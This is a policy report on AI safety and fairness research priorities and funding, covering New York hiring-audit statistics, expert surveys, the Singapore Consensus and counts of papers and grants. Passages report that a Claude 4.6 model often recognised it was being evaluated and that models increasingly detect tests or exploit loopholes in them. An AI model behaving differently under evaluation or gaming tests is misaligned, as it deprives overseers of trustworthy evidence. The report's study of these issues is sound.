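| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 380 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | about 3,200 |
| 2% and 1.6% | 0.80 | about 17,300 |

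Confirming a ratio of 0.8 between two groups' selection rates takes about 45 times as many applicants when an employer selects one person in fifty as when it selects half. The lower rate requires about 17,300 applicants from each group, which few employers have, especially when one group is small.

New York allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This makes the sample larger, but the result may describe the vendor's other customers. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so its results did not measure anything about the tool.

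Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, because each added comparison is another chance of a false alarm. The city's seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make fourteen groups. If a tool treats them all equally, and thirteen are each compared with the fourteenth at a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one gap will look significant is about 49%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

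The statistical methods here are mostly standard. A regulator could require a margin of error beside every ratio, which would also be better than dropping small groups. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, and most of those omissions concerned Indigenous people.

### Testing language models in hiring and lending

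Language models make correspondence experiments much easier. In these experiments, researchers send out identical applications under different names and compare the responses. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* adapted this method to models that assess job applicants. A researcher can put the same résumé through a model thousands of times, so sample size is hardly a problem, and nobody needs to know a real applicant's race.

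But the experiment detects only the effect of the name. A model that marks down career breaks may treat "Emily" and "Michael" identically and still reject more women. Detecting this requires data on real applicants. The result may also depend on the employer's instructions to the model, so a test that a vendor runs with its own instructions is weak evidence of how the model behaves at a particular firm.

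Lenders' existing checks don't work well for language models. Black and colleagues report that many firms sort a model's inputs into green, yellow and red lists according to how closely they track race or sex. Language models take free text, which has no short list of inputs to sort and no obvious ones to remove one at a time.

The profit comparison in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* needs only the lender's prices and the borrowers' repayments, so it would work for any kind of pricing model. But repayment can take years, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model, and lenders never see repayment outcomes for the people they turn down. A public laboratory could shorten the wait by keeping a confidential set of past applications with known outcomes and running each new model on it, much as the US government tests face recognition.

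### What researchers found in New York

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked for the audit reports that New York City's hiring law requires and for the notices that tell applicants about hiring software. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

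The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for a missing audit that may or may not be a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using software covered by the law for New York jobs to comply.

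The published audits were suspiciously favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had a reason to hide bad results, because the fine for not complying was at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination suit could cost far more.

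Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later collection, found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit reports many ratios and needs only one low one to count, which reduces the apparent contradiction with the earlier finding. They also found that 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. The city's definition should make this impossible, since each group is supposed to be compared with the most selected group, so some audits apparently divided by the wrong number.

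The State Comptroller's auditors then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. When they called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper. The department also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it reviewed published audits.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI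 Consulting, which sells these audits.)

*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, but the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt's summary, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have started checking employers without a new law.

### Better methods or stronger enforcement

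Stronger enforcement would probably have produced more audits. A better metric would not have persuaded the 23 employers who said the law did not apply to them, or corrected the misrouting of calls. Better methods would have made the published audits more useful by dealing with missing data, margins of error and invented test data. Neither stronger enforcement nor better methods would have obliged an employer to fix a biased tool.

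Fair lending gives some idea of what enforcement can do. Examiners routinely visit US lenders and inspect their anti-discrimination work without waiting for a complaint. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a lender covered by fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance, and interviewees said that examinations drove the work much more than lawsuits did. The interviews aren't evidence of how much this work reduced discrimination, and lenders willing to talk may be better than average. Still, different metrics can't easily explain the contrast with New York, since lenders also use impact ratios.

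Enforcement alone left the quality of testing very uneven, however. Interviewees said regulators had given no exact guidance on how to measure disparity, so firms chose their own methods and thresholds. Many tested only for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that. The exception was the inference of race from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which inspects lenders, published a small piece of research on this method, and many lenders began using it because they took the paper as tacit permission.

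Outside researchers also helped enforcement in New York, though more modestly. The city keeps no public register of audits, so it took the 32 companies whose audits it reviewed from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled by hand. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and some employers overwrote old audits with new ones at the same web address. The city could have made this search unnecessary by requiring employers to submit copies of their audits.

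## Expert surveys and consensus reports on research priorities

Comparing laws with methods produces a long list of missing research, but a funder still has to decide what to pay for first. Several groups have asked experts what should take priority, and nearly all of these groups asked researchers. The few studies of regulators were mostly about staff and skills, and nobody seems to have asked regulators to rank the research.

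### The 2025 survey of researchers

The most detailed ranking comes from *Expert Survey*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas under 20 headings, such as robustness, fairness and cybersecurity. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people whose papers they had picked as examples of work in those areas. Only 53 (about 10%) took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described themselves, one worked mainly for a government.

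Respondents chose the headings that matched their expertise and rated the areas under them. For each area they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
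- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the averages:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. Multiplying the two ratings favours areas that score fairly well on both over areas that score very well on only one. For example, access control (restricting who and what can reach a model's internal numbers) scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while measuring uncertainty in a model's predictions scored 3.75 on both. Both areas' ratings add up to 7.5, but access control ranked 44th with a product of 13.06, and uncertainty measurement ranked 35th with 14.06.

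| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
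| 5 | Tests for cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 10–11 |
| 73 | Protecting models from people who try to copy them through queries | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 | 3–4 |
| 74 | Why very large models can generalise better | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | "Implicit bias" of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | How training searches for a good model | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

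(AI agents are systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. "Implicit bias" here has nothing to do with discrimination. It means a training algorithm's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others.)

The exact ranking means little because so few people rated each area. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its promise score would have been 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth.

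The ranking of the area now in sixth place, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, is much better supported. Sixteen people rated it, more than any other area, and they agreed more closely than on any other area in the consensus tables. The average of its two variances was 0.29 (zero would mean that everyone gave the same rating). At the other extreme, the average variance was 2.80 for AI designs that allow mathematical guarantees of safety. Their mean importance of 3.92 reflects divided opinion rather than shared mild approval, because ratings that vary this much must include several 5s and at least one 1.

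The general pattern is more reliable than the individual ranks. Respondents rated tests, monitoring and forecasting highly, and the theory of machine learning poorly. They also thought some security work was very important but would need more than $10 million or two years.

O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional. One of them, Kraprayoon, was less cautious the following month in a policy memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025), writing of "substantial expert consensus" on priority areas. That is fair for the ratings of hidden abilities, but the top-rated area had only three or four ratings, which can't establish a consensus.

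The ranking contains only 76 of the 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the other 29 because fewer than three people had rated their importance or their tractability. That removed all six areas of fairness research and everything under accountability, ethics and privacy. The accountability areas included audit tools, watermarks and automated checks of legal compliance, which are among the most directly useful to a regulator.

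The survey has almost no data on how important experts consider fairness, so it does not show that they consider it unimportant. Even with more respondents from the field, fairness might not have rated much higher because of how the survey defined importance. Discrimination in hiring rarely causes deaths, so a respondent who took the definition literally could have rated it important only by believing that it costs over $10 billion.

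### The Singapore Consensus and its 2026 edition

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The drafters combined proposals from the first *International AI Safety Report* with more than a dozen other agendas, including those of AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then revised the text over several rounds of written and in-person comments.

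The original edition divided the field into three parts. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it to do that and check that it does. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a second meeting on 18 and 19 May, added societal resilience because incidents had multiplied over the past year. Societal resilience means preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. It includes incident reporting, faster repair of vulnerable software and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

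The new edition also sorts its priorities by policy area, such as cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and AI agents. This is more convenient for officials than a list sorted by technique, and it sometimes shows that a lack of research isn't the main problem. On child sexual abuse material, the report describes the science as comparatively mature and identifies poor standardisation and adoption as the problem. More generally, it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. These findings are more believable because they come from researchers asking for research money, who had little reason to volunteer them.

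Where the science is weak, one of the most urgent problems is that some models can detect when they are being tested. The report cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo found that a Claude 4.6 model's outputs mentioned being evaluated so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. A regulator that accepts a developer's test results has the same problem.

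Unlike a survey, a consensus reached through comments involves no scores and doesn't record how many people disagreed. It also tends to favour topics to which nobody strongly objects. Contributors to the 2026 edition included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and ByteDance, and the report emphasises "areas of mutual interest", where companies and countries can cooperate without giving up much competitive advantage. Regulators sometimes need research that companies would rather not see, such as a way to prove that a developer's account of its training data is false. This tendency to avoid objectionable topics seems to have been fairly weak here, because the priorities include secure access for independent evaluators and hardware that could verify whether companies keep their commitments.

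The limits on scope matter more for fairness. Neither the main text nor the list of policy areas has a section on fairness, although the report mentions inequality among the effects that researchers should study. The report covers general-purpose AI but not systems built for a single task, which excludes a lot of software that scores borrowers or job applicants.

### Gaps in the evidence on risk

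Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, summarise what is known about the risks of general-purpose AI and make no policy recommendations. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise them. They start from what they call the evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence.

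They identify several gaps that make the dilemma worse:

- Tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed.
- Criminals certainly use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but there is little systematic data on how often this happens or how much harm it does.
- Nobody knows how quickly AI will improve between now and 2030. Progress could stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

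These gaps call for different kinds of spending. Developing better tests requires researchers with access to advanced models. Police forces, banks and consumer agencies could provide data on fraud if someone paid them to record cases in the same way. That work is closer to official statistics than to computer science, so a funder who equated AI safety research with work on models would overlook it.

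The 2025 edition of the report also discussed bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and refers readers to a United Nations panel and others for the rest. Bias remains an unsolved problem, but an official who used the 2026 edition as a guide to research needs would not find fairness covered there.

In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The sample was five times the size of O'Brien and colleagues', but the study prioritizes risks, not research, and research money doesn't always do the most good when spent on the gravest risk.

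### What regulators say they need

In the UK, the government's Office for AI commissioned a study that asked regulators about AI directly. For The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. They found gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, within organisations and among individual staff. Many regulators were at an early stage, and they shared the same obstacles: too little knowledge and skill, poor coordination, difficulty managing change and a lack of money. (Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, put it more bluntly and called most of them "badly unprepared".)

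The interviewees asked for a shared vocabulary for AI, a map of where companies in each sector use it and what the risks are, ways to anticipate new risks, joint training, and a common pool of experts. Staff were hard to recruit and keep.

The Turing Institute recommended a shared hub to provide all this, based at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The Institute itself fits that description, so its recommendation deserves more caution than the interview findings.

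In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to improve its regulators' AI capabilities, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024). That is only slightly more than the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues imagined spending on a single research area.

European authorities have similar worries about the AI Act. In *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel*, Janssen called the authorities' ability to supervise AI a "pivotal question". He supervises AI at the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) and chairs a European working group of the authorities responsible for AI. The RDI has worked with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on case studies, good practices and training for supervisors. From this work, the RDI and UNESCO concluded that building the capacity to supervise AI takes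 institutional as well as technical change.

Some of the most specific evidence concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the authorities will need to combine technical, legal and fundamental-rights expertise and work with equality and data-protection agencies. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country, and that each new use needs its own test environment, which takes a long time to set up. These are the impressions of a team that assesses AI systems for companies, not survey results, but they suggest a research project to develop test environments that an authority could reuse.

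Countries also seem better able to do research than to apply it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for safety research and risk modelling in 11 of them. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for adversarial testing and audits, and only five had them for reducing risks and controlling how AI systems are deployed.

### Where the lists agree

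| Research or other need | O'Brien and colleagues | 2026 Singapore Consensus | Studies of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Near the top | Priority | Not named |
| Forecasts of new abilities or risks | Top | Priority | Named in the UK |
| Data on where AI is used and whom it harms | Outside the survey's scope | Priority | Named in the UK |
| Tools and access for outside audits | Listed, too few ratings | Priority | Test environments and assessment skills, in the EU |
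| Understanding how models work inside | Mixed ratings | Included | Not named |
| Shared vocabulary, training and pooled experts | Outside the survey's scope | Not a research priority | Central in the UK |
| Fairness | Listed, too few ratings | No section of its own | Fundamental-rights expertise in the EU; not a key finding in the UK |

The priorities of researchers and regulators overlap most clearly in anticipating risks, but the two groups mean somewhat different things by it. The researchers' top area is predicting what larger models will be able to do, while a financial regulator is more likely to want to know which decisions banks will hand over to AI next year. Neither group's list includes the work needed to connect the two.

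Data on the use and effects of AI may be a better place to start. The British regulators wanted this data, the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes it, and Bengio and colleagues report that it is lacking. It would also help with fairness, because regulators can't check software for discrimination if they don't know it is being used.

Dangerous-capability tests are missing from the regulators' column, but this is only weak evidence that regulators don't want them. The Turing Institute interviewed regulators of particular sectors before ChatGPT was released, and asked them about readiness. Fairness may also be missing from the key findings because the interviewers didn't ask for research topics.

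Agreement among the researchers' lists is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent opinions, because the lists share sources and people, as is normal in a small field. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which draws on that report. Ben Bucknall, who helped compile the catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance, contributed to the 2026 editions of the report and the Consensus, and to the Delphi study. O'Brien and colleagues used that catalogue to structure their own list.

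### How the questions shape the answers

O'Brien and colleagues told respondents that the survey would guide funders, then asked them to rate areas they knew well. This gave respondents an obvious incentive to promote their own work. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check how many did so. However, the lowest scores came from people who had chosen the theory of deep learning as a field they knew, which is some evidence against widespread self-promotion.

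A less obvious problem is that different people rated different areas. If three strict raters score one area and three generous raters score another, the second can score higher even if all six would have ranked the first above it. A better survey would have everyone rate a few common areas as well as their own, so that analysts could correct for differences in strictness.

The choice of question matters even more for a regulator, because the survey did not cover who could use the results. A regulator might require access control, for example, but most of the engineering has to happen inside the company. A method for examining records of hiring decisions could change an enforcement case next year, but it would score low on a scale that starts at 100 deaths.

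Rankings also go out of date quickly. O'Brien and colleagues noted on publication that reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer, had already created new challenges. The Singapore Consensus needed a fourth part after one year. Regulators' need for staff and a shared vocabulary probably changes more slowly, but the best survey of those needs is now four years old. Another could be run through the global network of AI supervisory authorities that UNESCO announced in December 2025, according to BABL AI's *UNESCO announces new AI project*.

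A government deciding whether a research agenda would help its regulators could ask:

1. Which regulator would use the result, and for which decision? A test for help with biological weapons is of no use to a city department that checks hiring audits.
2. Did anyone from that regulator help to choose the topics?
3. If the method existed tomorrow, would the regulator have the staff, the data and the legal power to use it?
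4. Could it work if the developer didn't want it to?
5. Which harms did the agenda's scope or definitions exclude before anyone gave an opinion?
6. When did the experts answer, and would the method still work on the systems that companies are selling by the time it is ready?

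## Counts of spending, papers and staff

Nobody keeps a single set of accounts for AI safety and fairness research, so analysts estimate its size from records created for other purposes.

### How the counting works

The most common method is to collect papers and classify them by topic, which a language model can now do from titles and abstracts. This measures published work rather than spending, so a proof that took one professor a summer counts the same as an experiment that used $1 million of computing time. Research that a company keeps private isn't counted.

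Analysts can also search grant databases, which do include amounts. But *Spurring Science*, a study of federal grants by Georgetown University's CSET, warns that US agencies report grants so differently that any analysis suffers, no matter how carefully analysts collect the data.

The quickest method is to add up announced budgets. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the total for 2024 at $111.2 million. More than half of that came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, and $10 million came from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In a table for the same year, a reader put the total at $189 million, expecting foundations to give more and including $30 million for safety teams inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce.

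The post estimates spending on the company teams separately. It multiplies the number of safety researchers at four companies by their average salary, then doubles the result to allow for offices, computers and other costs. That gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. According to the post, this is probably too low, because AI companies spend far more on computing than the charities on which the doubling is based.

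Adding up budgets can also count the same dollar twice. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $5 million towards the NSF's programme and pays for part of another fund on the list. The total leaves out fairness research because the post deliberately covers only risks from advanced AI.

### What share of AI papers is about safety

The best-known estimate is that safety articles made up about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023, even though their number grew by 312% over the period. It comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles in those years.

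ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes work on robustness, explanations of a system's outputs, alignment and unwanted bias, so the 2% includes much fairness research. It excludes most privacy research and any argument about what fairness should mean. ETO describes its results as estimates. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO used their labels to develop a program that classified the rest.

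By a rough, updated estimate from ETO's newer data, which run to 2024, a little under 3% of AI articles are about safety. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, which is 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles.

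The 2% and 3% figures don't show growth, because they come from two editions that aren't comparable. ETO has changed its data on authors' employers and its classification of research fields. In the older data, American authors accounted for 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, when the field was much bigger, yet the American count is lower.

Counts of papers at leading AI conferences give much higher shares. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. *Brainrot* (2026) covers a similar group of conferences but focuses on generative AI.

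| Count | What it includes | Papers covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Robustness, explanation, alignment, bias | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Calculated from ETO's newer data | The same | AI articles in English, 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| Silva, safety only | Aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| Silva, safety and ethics | The above plus fairness, privacy and accountability | Ten conferences, 2025 | 12.4% |
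| *Brainrot* | Safety of generative AI, including harmful information | Leading conferences, 2025 | about 12% |

ETO uses one of the broadest definitions but finds the smallest share, probably because it divides by every English-language article on AI. A great many of those articles apply an existing technique to crops or X-rays, while the conferences mostly publish research on AI itself. The share also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety research made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021.

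Silva compared results with an earlier study that used a broader definition, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Comparing how the two studies classified the same papers isolates the effect of the definition. Of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Agreement on ethics was much higher, at 81%.

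The definition also changes the trend. Silva's figure for safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023 and 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* reports a smaller relative rise, from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. An official could cite Silva to show that the field is growing rapidly, or *Brainrot* to show that it has grown only a little faster than AI research as a whole.

### Fairness, and the work that regulators could use

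Silva's separate count of ethics papers shows that fairness research has not shrunk but has grown more slowly than safety research. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers from 2020 to 2025, and safety overtook it in 2025 (1,282 papers to 1,213). Fairness and discrimination made up 42% of the ethics papers over the six years, or 1,778 papers. That is 2.6% of everything the conferences published, compared with 3.1% for safety.

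More safety research does little for fairness, because different people do fairness research. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. In Silva's data, eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. That number is low partly because the counting rules put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva, who argues that the safety field neglects racism, acknowledges this and adds a test that doesn't depend on the labels. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm as a safety problem.

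A second language model agreed with Silva's first screening of papers 98% of the time. Agreement on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper was 85%, which is only moderate after allowing for chance. The totals are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, but the imprecision is too small to account for a thirteenfold rise.

For a regulator, the topics within each group matter more than the totals. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 13 safety papers are mainly about auditing and third-party evaluation, and 11 are about tests for dangerous capabilities. The ethics group has 178 papers on auditing, which brings the total for both groups to 191, or about one in every 360 papers that the conferences published in six years.

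That undercounts the useful work, since each paper gets only one main topic and companies and institutes publish many evaluations as reports rather than papers. Even so, safety's rising share of papers is weak evidence that regulators are getting better tools.

### Public grants

The most careful count of American grants is in *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, and covers 2018 to 2022. The Federation searched the records of the NSF's computer science directorate and found about 1,000 grants a year. It drew 100 at random from each year, discarded those unrelated to AI and sorted the rest by their main aim.

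Between 10% and 15% of the AI money went to what the Federation calls trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy rose from under 1% to 5% or 6%. The total was about 18% when counting grants with trustworthiness as a secondary aim.

The estimate for fairness rests on few grants. Each year's sample had fewer than 100 grants after the Federation removed those unrelated to AI. If grants are of similar size, 2% of that is fewer than two grants a year, so one large award could change the figure a lot. The Federation, which wants the NSF to spend more on this research, warns that its numbers are neither exact nor conclusive. It also found that programmes specifically for trustworthy AI received about $20 million of the nearly $800 million a year the NSF spent on AI.

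NSF announced $10.9 million for one of those programmes, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and another foundation. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the UK AISI's Alignment Project awarded £27 million in its first round. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada contributed $1 million for four more projects in the same scheme.

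Nobody seems to have published a count of grants that can be compared across countries. The World Internet Conference's 24-country assessment covers whether governments have particular arrangements in place, but not how much they spend.

Article counts by country are a weak substitute for figures on public funding. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles, Chinese authors to 12%, German authors to 5%, and British and Indian authors to 4% each. The data assigns authors to countries by employer, so an American company's research counts as American whether or not the US government paid for any of it. It also omits anything published only in Chinese.

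### Researchers and computing power

Public money buys less research if the researchers and computers are in industry. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Those figures are for AI as a whole. Universities still publish more safety research than companies. Eight of the ten biggest producers of safety articles in ETO's latest list are universities or public academies. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, and Google has 363. But Google's articles have about 200 citations each and Carnegie Mellon's about 90, so companies have more influence than their paper counts suggest.

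The National AI Research Resource, supported by 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, is the main American attempt to give university researchers more computing power. Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* reports that it has given more than 400 research teams access to computers and data, and that the NSF will pay up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That averages at most $7 million a year, which would be too little for each of those teams to train a large model. Granted AI sells help with finding grants, and its figures need checking against official ones.

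Researchers outside AI companies lack information about how people use AI products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the software that companies already use to monitor their models could give outside researchers structured access, but that they would probably need legal protection. Without it, research on systems in use would have to rely on partnerships with the companies.

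### Public money beside private investment

These sums cover different years and different things, so the table shows scale and nothing finer.

| Money | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public or partly public** | | | |
| US agencies outside defence, all AI research | 2021 | US$1.5 billion | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| US federal AI research, possibly a request and not actual spending | Fiscal year 2025 | US$3.3 billion | Granted AI |
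| NSF, all AI research | Per year, early 2020s | nearly US$800 million | Federation of American Scientists |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, including foundation money | 2023 | US$10.9 million | NSF |
| Alignment Project, first round | 2026 | £27 million | Griffin |
| Canadian projects in the same scheme | 2026 | $1 million, presumably Canadian | Brooks |
| **Mostly foundations** | | | |
| Research on risks from advanced AI | 2024 | US$111.2 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
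| **Private** | | | |
| Industry spending on AI worldwide | 2021 | over US$340 billion | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| Venture capital for four companies | One quarter of 2026 | US$188 billion | Granted AI |

In 2021, the only year with figures for both, industry worldwide spent over 200 times as much on AI as US agencies outside defence. This ratio does not establish whether public research is underfunded.

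Most private money goes to chips, buildings, electricity and sales staff rather than to research like the publicly funded kind. Developing a better statistic for measuring disparities in hiring requires none of those, and a government could fund all the good ideas on that subject for a tiny fraction of $188 billion.

The ratio of public safety spending to private AI investment can also change when the amount of safety research doesn't. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on safety research while private investment rises from $50 billion to $200 billion. The ratio falls from 0.2% to 0.05%, although researchers are doing as much as before. They may need to do more if the new investment led to more systems that need checking.

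The right amount of funding also depends on what the next grant would achieve, which may be little if qualified people are scarce. Better evidence of underfunding would be a list of strong proposals that funders turned down for lack of money, or a test that a regulator needs and a competent team has offered to build. In the economic models of optimal spending, the right amount depends on how well the research works, which counts of papers or dollars don't measure.

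### The one-third proposal

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers made the best-known proposal for how much AI research funding should go to safety. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, called on companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research funding to safety and ethical use. Bengio said this was urgent because AI was "progressing much faster than the precautions taken", according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*. A revised version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2024, added that only an estimated 1–3% of AI papers were about safety.

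These reasons support spending more, without justifying a third specifically. The proposal describes a third as comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable, but it doesn't calculate what that much research would achieve or explain why a quarter would be too little. The figure is best read as "a great deal more than now".

A fixed share is attractive in practice because nobody knows the right number of dollars, and funding would rise automatically as companies spend more on building powerful systems. The drawback is that funding would rise even when there is nothing useful to spend the extra money on.

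The rule would have required the NSF to set aside about $267 million of its $800 million a year. If the Federation's estimate for the computer science directorate held across the whole agency, trustworthy AI was getting between $80 million and $120 million, so the NSF would have had to at least double that spending. Fairness would count towards the third because the proposal includes ethical use, but the rule would let a funder spend the whole amount on alignment.

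Enforcing the rule on companies would be harder, because they could relabel existing work as safety research. Silva disagrees with Roytburg and Miller about what counts as safety research, even though none of them has money at stake, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had relabeled its work.

No government appears to have adopted the one-third share, either for its own research or as a requirement for companies.

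### American cuts since 2025

The United States has since moved in the other direction on fairness. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, sent outside partners a new research agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreement didn't forbid research on discrimination, but it showed that NIST no longer sought work on measuring unequal treatment by race or sex.

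The following month the NSF began to cancel grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It cancelled more than 1,000 within weeks. Fairness research was clearly affected, because a proposal to measure discrimination by software can hardly avoid using terms related to discrimination. Counting the cancelled grants that concerned AI fairness would require sorting them by hand, as the Federation did for earlier years.

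The courts reversed only some of the cancellations. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, and in August an appeals court declined to suspend the order. A judge in New York denied a group of states similar relief from the NSF's policies. Whether researchers got their grants back therefore depended partly on who employed them, which is unrelated to the value of their research.

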